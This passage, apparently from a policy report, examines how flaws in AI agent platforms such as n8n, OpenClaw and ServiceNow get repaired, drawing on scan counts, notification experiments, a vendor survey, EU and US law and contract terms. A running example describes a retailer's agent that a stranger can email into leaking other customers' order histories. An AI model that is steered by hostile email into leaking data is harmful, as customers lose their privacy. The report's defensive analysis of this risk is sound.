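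All these counts are rough. Censys found only 26,512 exposed hosts with Ni8mare, a quarter of Shadowserver's first figure. A server may drop out of the count because its owner updated it, switched it off or put it behind a firewall. Servers running an old version are not always open to attack. King (2026) reports in *The Ni8mare Test* that the security company Horizon3.ai checked its customers' systems and found none that attackers could exploit through Ni8mare, even among those running vulnerable versions.

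### Why the OpenClaw counts are harder to read

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers or rented servers, often with permission to execute commands and read messages. Its developers fixed a serious flaw on 29 January 2026. Two days later, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 copies exposed to the internet, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. On 9 February, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that 12,812 copies were open to takeover, many because their owners had not installed available fixes (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026). HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports that 78% of exposed copies ran older versions.

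*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) concludes that the number of exposed copies fell by 53% in six weeks, from SecurityScorecard's peak of 135,000 in February to a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March, but the two companies used different scans. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January and March, although its second search was broader. Neither comparison shows how many owners installed a fix.

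CyberDesserts points out that a scan misses an agent once its owner closes the port, the numbered channel through which outsiders reach the program. The agent still runs the same version with the same permissions, and it can still read a hostile email.

Keeping OpenClaw up to date is also a lot of work. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May, almost six a day. One update can fix many flaws, so owners don't need to update that often, but an up-to-date copy could have known flaws within days.

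Langflow, a tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen, had a similar problem a year earlier. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* counted 1,156 exposed servers after a critical flaw in 2025. Of the 647 whose version was visible, 287 (44%) had the fix. Sometimes there is no fix for owners to install. The Stack (2026) reports that another security company told Langflow's developers about a different flaw in January 2026 and waited six months for a fix. That flaw was the third in Langflow that attackers exploited that year.

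Slow updating is common with other kinds of software too. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of a set of exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and the median fix took 32 days. By contrast, ServiceNow corrected most of the systems it hosts within a week of learning about its impersonation bug. The US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to fix the second n8n flaw within two weeks.

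### Experiments on notifying owners

If owners leave software unrepaired because they don't know about a flaw, telling them should help. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade, usually by scanning for vulnerable systems, notifying a random group of owners and leaving another group uninformed for a while.

An early test of emailing operators about a flaw followed Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in widely used encryption software that let strangers read a server's memory. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) studied about 150,000 machines and emailed the operators of some of them. Of the machines whose operators were emailed, 39.5% were soon repaired, compared with 26.8% in the group that got no email. The email led to about 13 extra repairs for every 100 machines, and about 60 stayed unrepaired.

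Later experiments tried different messages. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) studied 4,754 websites that had a setting that broke data-protection rules. Of the owners who were notified, 56.6% corrected it, compared with 9.2% of those who were not. The message and sender made a large difference. After a legal research group sent a letter warning about compliance, 76.3% of owners corrected the setting, but only 33.9% did after computer scientists sent an email about privacy.

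*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) also found letters more effective than email, in an experiment on websites that had accidentally published private files or technical details. Researchers watched the sites for a month, compared them with the sites of 304 owners they had not notified, and then notified every owner whose site was still vulnerable.

These results should be interpreted with some caution. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that owners may behave differently if they realise they are in an experiment, so researchers often hide that fact. Some tests were also too small to support firm conclusions. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* mentions one that divided 364 messages among ten groups, about 36 each. The same review reports that recipients often ask for a tool to check their repair, but providing one made little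 difference.

It can be more efficient to notify an organisation that many owners already trust. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three rounds of notification about a setting that lets strangers change the records that direct people to a website. The second round, in 2018, went to 168 national security response teams. After all three rounds, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains but only 53.59% of the vulnerable servers that held their records. A few servers probably held most of the domains, so their operators could fix thousands of domains at once. The second round went to every national team with vulnerable systems in its area, so there was no comparison group and it is unclear how many owners would have acted anyway. About 2% of the response teams replied that the problem was outside their mandate.

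The recall calculation earlier assumed that the vendor reaches 70% of owners and that half of them act, so 35% of the owners sent a warning repair their agents. That figure is invented, but it is close to the 33.9% for an ordinary email in the website experiment. A vendor can probably do better than a stranger because it can put the warning inside the product and the customer already knows who it is.

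But the websites needed only a small correction that visitors would never notice. Asking the retailer to have an employee approve 3,000 replies a day is a much bigger request. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on makers of AI agents, so their response could be considerably worse.

### The Sinch survey

Scans can't reveal the settings of agents on a vendor's servers, so the main evidence about these agents comes from surveys. Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and call-handling systems, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries in early 2026. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for using AI to communicate with customers.

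Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had deployed such an agent had shut one down or gone back to an earlier version because of a "governance failure".

| Has your organisation withdrawn an agent because of a governance failure? | Share |
|---|---:|
| Yes, it leaked personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, it gave false answers or put the brand at risk | 20.8% |
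| Yes, nobody could properly audit what it had done | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

Among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch (2026) attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that other companies miss. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says the most advanced organisations see failures sooner rather than having fewer of them.

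Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) reports that 78% of technical leaders surveyed knew of an AI agent being withdrawn, compared with 69% of business leaders. People closer to the systems seem to hear about more failures, so organisations that watch their agents closely might too.

However, other explanations would produce the same result. Organisations with mature guardrails may have more agents. If every agent had the same independent chance of being withdrawn, an organisation would need only 23% more agents than average for its chance of withdrawing at least one to rise from 74% to 81%. An organisation may also have built its guardrails because an earlier agent leaked data. The survey would then count that leak as a failure despite mature guardrails, even though it happened before they were built.

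A company with a rehearsed procedure may also be more willing to withdraw an agent over a minor problem. Some companies may have withdrawn agents that were simply disappointing. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* compares the survey with earlier analysis from the research company Gartner, which suggested businesses were retreating from AI customer service and hiring people again.

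The differences between industries don't fit Sinch's explanation well. If monitoring were the main reason for high figures, technology companies would presumably be near the top, but their figure was the lowest, at 66%. Financial companies with mature guardrails had deployed agents more widely than others in their industry, yet the industry's overall figure was only 69%. The monitoring explanation could still be right, because technology companies might both notice more failures and have fewer of them. Telling these effects apart would require knowing how many agents each organisation ran, for how long, and how many failures an outside auditor found.

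Sinch also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the communications infrastructure that its *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* links to success. The *Infrastructure* piece names satisfaction with that infrastructure as the best predictor of success, and its evidence includes a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and confidence in deploying AI. But confidence is a poor measure of success, because 75% of the confident organisations had withdrawn an agent, almost the same as the overall figure. Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026) says that an independent panel supplied the respondents and that Sinch did not direct the findings. This makes the basic counts more credible than the sales argument based on them.

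The 74% is good evidence that large companies will stop an agent when they notice something wrong, but much weaker evidence about repair. A company that withdrew one of its 28 agents within an hour gives the same answer as one that let an agent leak data for months. Either company could also lack a complete list of its agents, a named owner for each one, or a procedure for retiring agents nobody needs.

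### From buying a tool to keeping it current

A company that says it has an agent registry or a posture tool may only have bought a licence. It may have connected the tool to Copilot Studio but not to the Salesforce agents its sales team built. Or it may have connected everything a year ago but since stopped reading the findings.

| Stage | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool | A budget and a contract | The licence covers only part of the organisation |
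| Connecting every platform | Administrators of each platform to grant access | Nobody knows about one of the platforms |
| Acting on findings | Someone who understands each agent and may change it | Findings become tickets that nobody closes |
| Keeping it current | Regular work on connections, rules and logins | A connection fails and the dashboard looks reassuringly empty |

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 customers in the earlier example buy a posture tool. Of those, 350 connect all their platforms, 175 act on the findings, and 120 are still doing so a year later. (These numbers are invented.) A survey of tool ownership would find 70%, but only 12% of the 1,000 customers would be able to repair a newly discovered flaw.

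Survey results may also depend on who is asked. In healthcare, Sinch found that 36% of top executives described their organisation's guardrails as fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them. A twofold difference is a good reason to check the systems themselves, although the two groups may have worked at different organisations.

The n8n counts are useful because they measure the last stage directly. They are based on the version number each server returns, so they don't depend on what owners say in surveys.

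### Why organisations neglect their agents

Cost is the most obvious reason for partial deployment. At $15 per user per month, Agent 365 licences for 40 people who manage agents would cost $7,200 a year. Licences for 5,000 employees who have agents do work on their behalf would cost $900,000 a year. A company might be tempted to license one department and leave the rest until the next year.

Large companies do spend money on this. In Sinch's survey, 76% were investing in trust, security and compliance, more than the 63% investing in AI development itself. A shortage of skilled people may be harder to solve. The retailer's support team, for example, may have no engineer. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* reports that 87% of North American organisations said their AI engineers spend at least half their time building guardrails and other safety controls. These are managers' estimates, but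 they suggest that the people who could repair old agents are already busy with new ones.

Makers also leave their jobs. If 15% of employees change jobs each year, and makers leave at the same rate, 39% of agents will have lost their maker after three years. Someone can formally take over an agent in a minute, but they need much longer to learn, for example, why the first maker let it send replies without approval, and they usually have another job to do.

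Findings pile up for the same reason. If an administrator needs 20 minutes to look at a flagged agent, contact its owner and decide what to do, 300 findings would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. During that time the tool will produce more findings, and many will be false alarms. An administrator who can't finish the list may reasonably deal with the most alarming entries and ignore the rest.

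Fear of breaking something is a sensible reason to delay an update, but the delay can last too long. Owners who couldn't update n8n immediately could block Ni8mare by closing the web forms and other public entry points that start their workflows. A company that receives complaints through such a form would then stop receiving them. An administrator who closes the form will hear from angry colleagues the same day, but leaving it open will probably cause no immediate trouble, because most vulnerable servers don't suffer a serious attack in any given week.

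Finally, much of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that runs the tool. When Zerobot takes over an n8n server, it can use the machine to attack organisations that don't use n8n. If the retailer's agent leaks order histories, the customers whose addresses it exposes suffer much of the harm.

In an invented example, checking every reply takes a retailer 50 hours a day at $25 an hour, or about $456,000 a year. Without the checks, there is a 10% chance each year of a leak that costs the retailer $1 million and its customers $4 million. The checks would save the retailer an average of $100,000 a year, which is far less than they cost. Including customers' losses, they would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year, which makes them worth paying for. Slightly different figures would change the answer.

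The retailer would decide differently if the repair were cheaper. If, for $10,000, a developer could limit the agent to looking up the sender's own orders, and this removed even half the risk, the retailer would save money in the first year and so have a reason to make the repair without outside pressure. Making safe repairs cheap may therefore do more than warning customers again.

### Insurers, large buyers and managed services

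The market could plausibly correct much of this neglect. Companies once ran their own email servers and maintained them badly, and many now pay a specialist to run them. Insurers, large buyers and managed services could improve the maintenance of agents in a similar way.

Hinton points out that cyber insurers can see exposed n8n servers from outside, just as Censys can. An insurer could scan a company before renewing its policy and ask it to update the servers first. Unlike the researchers in the notification experiments, the insurer would know whom to contact and could raise the premium if the company did nothing. The strong response to letters about legal compliance suggests that owners take notice when ignoring a message has consequences.

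So far, this argument is only about what insurers could do. The latest Censys study found critical flaws in a high share of n8n servers, so insurers haven't closed the gap, although many of those servers may belong to hobbyists or uninsured businesses. An owner can also pass an outside scan by closing a port and leaving the old version running. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the insurer can't see whether a person approves the agent's emails, so it has to ask the customer. The answer may depend on whether an executive or a manager fills in the form.

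Large buyers have influence over vendors. In Sinch's survey, 86% of organisations had considered or were considering other communications providers. If a few big customers refuse to buy a platform without safe defaults and a tested rollback feature, the vendor may add both for everyone, including small customers that could never have negotiated for them. But buyers still have to maintain the agents they build. Every organisation in the survey was large, and 98% were increasing their spending on AI communications, yet most had had to withdraw an agent.

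Managed services have the best evidence behind them. A provider that runs the software itself can install an update without waiting for each customer, as ServiceNow did on its own servers. By contrast, at most a third of vulnerable n8n servers seem to have been fixed over two months. Moving from self-hosted to hosted agents would therefore remove many of the delays seen in the scans. But providers can neglect updates too. ClawBeat's *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), a summary of preliminary tests by the research company SemiAnalysis, reports basic unpatched flaws at various companies that rent out computers for AI.

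A managed service could also maintain the configuration for a monthly fee. Its staff could keep the registry complete, investigate findings and test each new model version, which would help a customer with no security team. They would still need someone at each customer to tell them which of an agent's messages can wait for approval, such as some of the retailer's replies, and which can't, such as the power company's warnings. To learn this, a provider with hundreds of customers would have to spend time with the people who use each agent, and customers would have to pay for that time.

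## What law and contracts require of vendors and customers

Only a law or a contract can oblige companies to repair their agents, though insurers and large buyers can press them to. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, its Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices, and its new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone.

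These three laws give vendors clear duties for some flaws in platform code, but none plainly requires anyone to change the dangerous combination of settings in the retailer's support agent. EU data protection law gives the retailer a general duty to keep customers' records secure, but it doesn't specify which settings would be enough.

### Recall and correction in the AI Act

The AI Act defines recalling a system as getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). It treats repair as a separate kind of corrective action. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A vendor that hosts an agent would recall it by disabling it for existing customers, and withdraw it by no longer offering it to new ones.

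The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system (or has someone develop it) and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the organisations using it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

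According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems, called deployers, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system could be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

Together these duties cover much of a recall, since they require someone to watch for danger, tell others about it and act. But neither article sets a deadline for completing the repair or requires the provider to count the repaired systems, as US carmakers must.

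Both articles also apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Answering emails about deliveries is not one of the listed purposes. The European Commission says in its answers to companies' questions that the Act's ordinary definitions cover AI agents, but that minimal-risk systems carry no obligations. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

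The retailer's agent deals with the public, so it does fall under a lighter rule that people must be able to know they are dealing with an AI. The transparency duties would not help anyone repair the agent. They largely apply from 2 August 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

### Which duties apply now

The duties to correct and suspend do not apply yet, even for high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them, and Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), is that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of them.

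| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other AI Act rules, including transparency |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products supplied after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems with listed purposes |
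| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under *Article 93, EU AI Act*, the European Commission can already ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission gives 2 August as the start date of its enforcement powers (European Commission, 2026). Such a request could affect every agent that uses the model. But the power is for breaches of the Act and serious risks across the EU, so it is unlikely to help with a single retailer's leak. It also does not extend to customers' settings.

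### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose the retailer copies its support agent and changes the copy's instructions so that it ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of that system. The retailer would then have to carry out the required checks before using the agent, and correct or disable it if it later broke the rules.

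The vendor would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but the amended article requires it to supply the new provider with adequate technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could probably meet that condition with a sentence in its terms. The retailer would then be responsible for assessing a platform whose code it cannot inspect.

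The retailer might even be the provider from the start, because the definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system for its own use. The maker at the retailer wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, which looks like development, but the vendor wrote all the code.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes harder cases, including one in which a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a recruitment system weighs candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The risk may change even though the code and training data stay the same. It is unclear whether this is a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or purpose and would require a new assessment.

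In another example, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and some HR staff start using it to compare job candidates. Nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system, so it is uncertain whether the company has become the provider of one. An agent that can plan and use tools might also start doing high-risk work on its own, and Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to that.

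A similar problem arises when one system relies on another's output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update to the first system could make the second less reliable, even if nobody changed the second. The combination would then be more dangerous, although it may be that neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

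A more important gap for anyone organising a recall is that the Act does not appear to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The vendor may therefore not know that its platform is now sorting job applications, and Schnurr doubts that vendors with many customers could monitor every use. Microsoft and other companies support the series in which the paper appeared, but Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions, and the gap is present in the text of the Act.

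### Updates and reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a better fit for ordinary software flaws, but mainly when the customer runs the software. According to the Commission's July 2026 guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers a product if the supplier provides it for users to run themselves, for instance by downloading it, but usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely. The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover the retailer's agent if it ran on the vendor's servers, but it would cover the platform software if the retailer hosted it.

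A server counts as part of a product if the manufacturer developed it, or had it developed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If a vendor offers a mobile app for managing agents, the law could cover part of the hosted platform behind the app. Technology's Legal Edge (2026) advises companies to assess whether a remote component is necessary to the product or merely an additional cloud feature. The answer may differ between two platforms that look the same to customers.

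From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of covered software must supply it with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Orrick puts this period at five years or more, unless people will use the product for less time. Security updates must generally be free and, where suitable, must install automatically unless the user opts out. This could help with the neglected n8n servers, which would update themselves unless the customer had turned automatic updates off.

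Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). It must follow with details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also tell affected users what they can do. Manufacturers must file similar reports for severe security incidents.

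The reporting deadline starts when a vendor learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, even if it found the flaw earlier. If the rule had applied a year earlier, n8n could still have waited almost two months to publicise the Ni8mare flaw, provided it knew of no attacks using it. It would have had to report its other serious flaw once it learned that the Zerobot network was exploiting it.

Hosted platforms may instead fall under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, or DORA, its law on financial companies' technology. NIS2 requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents and, when a serious threat may affect customers, to tell them how they can protect themselves. This warning is the closest equivalent in these laws to a recall notice for a hosted agent. A vendor would almost certainly have to send one if attackers were breaking in through its code. It is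 less clear whether 6,000 risky configurations would count as a serious threat if no attack were under way.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, even when the customer uses it over the internet, so it covers hosted platforms that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

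Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect is due to a missing security update and the product was still within its control. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers nearly always has that control. If the customer hosts the software and ignores an update, the vendor does not control installation and would normally not be liable for the missing fix. The directive does not directly require updates, but it gives vendors a financial reason to supply them.

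Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where no more specific rule applies, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. It is hard to argue that a customer who picks three settings from a vendor's menu has done this, because the vendor designed the menu and expected people to use it.

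A customer could also count as a manufacturer because it developed the agent for its own use. A court would first have to decide whether the configured agent is a separate product or just a way of using the vendor's product. The date is also uncertain, because a hosted platform that went on sale in 2025 and has changed every week since has no obvious point at which it became a new product.

The directive defines software broadly but covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal files, but not for a breach of privacy alone or a purely financial loss. If a retailer's agent sent a customer's order history to a stranger, the customer would usually have no claim under the directive. The retailer couldn't claim either, because the directive compensates only individuals.

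The power company's agent is a clearer case. Suppose a platform bug stops it from sending warnings of power cuts overnight, and a patient who depends on an electric breathing machine is injured because nobody arranged a backup battery. The patient could claim against the vendor, though a court might ask whether the missing warning or the power cut caused the injury. If the warnings didn't go out because the power company had required an employee to approve each one, the vendor could argue that its software worked as the customer had configured it.

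### Two flaws in the retailer's agent

Suppose the retailer sells to people in the EU and its vendor hosts the agent. In one version of the example, a bug like ServiceNow's lets a stranger impersonate an administrator and give the agent orders. In the other, the code works properly and the danger comes from the agent's three settings.

| Law | Flaw in the platform's code | Harmful combination of settings |
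|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No duty to repair a support agent; from December 2027, providers must correct high-risk ones | The same, but the customer may be the provider of a high-risk agent |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hosted platforms are usually outside; from December 2027, self-hosted software must get updates | Self-hosted software must have secure defaults, but the customer can change them |
| Product Liability Directive | The vendor may have to pay if the flaw causes injury, but not for a leak alone | Unclear who counts as the manufacturer; a leak alone is again outside |
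| Data protection law | Vendor and retailer must both protect personal data | The retailer must protect it, but the law lists no required settings |

Data protection law comes closest to settling the second version. The General Data Protection Regulation makes the retailer responsible because the retailer decides why and how to use its customers' data. The retailer must take security measures that suit the risk and notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to harm anyone. The vendor must protect the data it handles for the retailer and report any breach to the retailer without delay.

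An authority could reasonably decide that an agent's security was inadequate if a stranger could get other people's order histories by emailing it. It is harder to predict which repair the authority would accept, because requiring approval for every reply, restricting the agent to the sender's own orders, or blocking unknown recipients could each be enough at one company but not at another.

Authorities can also order an organisation to stop using personal data. Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI such an order in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks until it had made changes. That order covered one service from one company, whereas stopping the 6,000 risky agents this way would require authorities to investigate up to 1,000 customers separately or show that the vendor had failed to protect the data.

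### Recall powers in the United States

No US federal agency appears to have a general power to order a recall of the software agents that businesses use. For vehicles, NHTSA can order a manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it for free. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to agree to a recall before they are ordered to, as Tesla did with Autopilot.

Other recall powers also depend on the kind of product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of goods for household use, and the Food and Drug Administration can do so for medical devices, including some software. An agent that diagnosed patients might therefore be subject to recall, but one that answers a retailer's email is not.

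The Federal Trade Commission has broader authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, but it normally investigates one company at a time. Its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid barred the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. The order applied to Rite Aid as the user of the technology and did not require suppliers to find and repair similar systems at other shops.

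In 2024, the Commerce Department prohibited the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September, because of the company's exposure to the Russian government. Customers did not have to uninstall the software, but those who kept it had a security program that no longer received updates, so the ban is a poor model for a safety recall.

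Copying vehicle law would help with flaws in platform code, because an agency could order the vendor to correct them and report its progress. It would help less with flaws in settings, because vehicle law places duties on the manufacturer and none on the owner, and the customer often has to act to fix a configured agent.

### What contracts can settle

Contracts could fill many of these gaps, but standard terms for business software usually leave the customer with most of the risk. A typical vendor promises that its service will work broadly as the documentation describes. That promise covers a bug that lets strangers impersonate administrators, but not three risky settings that work as documented.

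AWS's standard customer agreement makes customers responsible for configuring AWS services properly and allows AWS to suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk. AWS may therefore stop a dangerous agent, but the agreement doesn't require it to look for one.

Contracts also commonly cap a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year, it might recover only 6% of the $1 million loss in the earlier example, even if a platform bug caused the loss. Large customers can negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but the retailer probably has to accept the vendor's terms.

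The cap applies only between the two companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The retailer also keeps its data protection duties, even if its contract assigns security to the vendor.

EU law already requires some companies to set out in their contracts what help suppliers will give. Under DORA, a bank's contract with a technology supplier must include assistance after an incident and the right to end the agreement in certain circumstances. For critical functions, it must also include an exit plan and give the bank rights to inspect the supplier. The AI Act will similarly require a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs. The Commission may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would be most useful to customers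 without specialist AI lawyers.

The contract for a configured agent should cover the decisions that would otherwise cause delay during an incident. It could allow the vendor to switch the retailer's agent to drafting replies as soon as attackers begin exploiting a flaw, and give the retailer 48 hours to choose a lasting repair. It could also require the vendor to preserve logs, provide a safe copy for testing and tell a named person when the agent's model changes. The parties need to keep that person's name current and reread the contract after signing it.

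Under the AI Act, a vendor that forbids high-risk uses does not have to help a customer that becomes the provider. But Schnurr points out that the separate duty to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system has no such exception. If the retailer ignores the ban and builds a recruitment agent, it is therefore unclear whether the vendor still has to help.

### Who should bear more of the duty

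Vendors make many choices that customers never notice, such as ServiceNow's agent-discovery defaults, which it left customers to change. A person with no security training who builds an agent is unlikely to find such a setting, but the vendor knows it exists and can contact every hosted customer.

Cost also favours giving vendors more responsibility. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose 500 customers would each need to spend $10,000 on a developer to restrict an agent to the sender's own orders. That comes to $5 million. If the vendor could build the same restriction into its platform for $500,000, making it do so would save $4.5 million, even before counting the customers who would never have hired a developer. (The numbers are invented.)

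But the vendor can't always prevent the accident without disrupting customers, because it doesn't know which customers' agents such a restriction would break. The customer also controls the agent's permissions, such as whether its database login can read payment details, and the vendor often can't check them. If vendors had to pay for every harmful configuration, they would have good reason to ban useful combinations of tools or inspect far more of their customers' data.

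Customers would also have less reason to be careful if someone else paid for their mistakes. The retailer saves money by sending replies without checking them, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the cost when this goes wrong. That argument is much stronger for a company that received a clear warning, had an affordable fix and did nothing for six months than for a small company that was never told about the danger.

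The law could impose duties on the vendor first and then on the customer. The vendor would have to provide safe defaults, search the configurations it hosts for combinations it knows are dangerous, warn the affected customers and offer them a tested repair. Each customer would then have a fixed period to accept that repair, use another one, or record why its agent was safe without a repair. If the customer did none of these, the vendor could restrict the agent.

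This division would make the vendor responsible for finding hosted agents and leave decisions about their work to the people who understand it. It would be hard to apply to self-hosted agents, which the vendor cannot search. The automatic restriction at the end could also do harm. If the power company's administrator had left and nobody answered the vendor's warnings, the agent might stop sending its overnight messages to people who depended on them. Such agents would need a backup before the deadline, and the vendor would have to know which agents these were.
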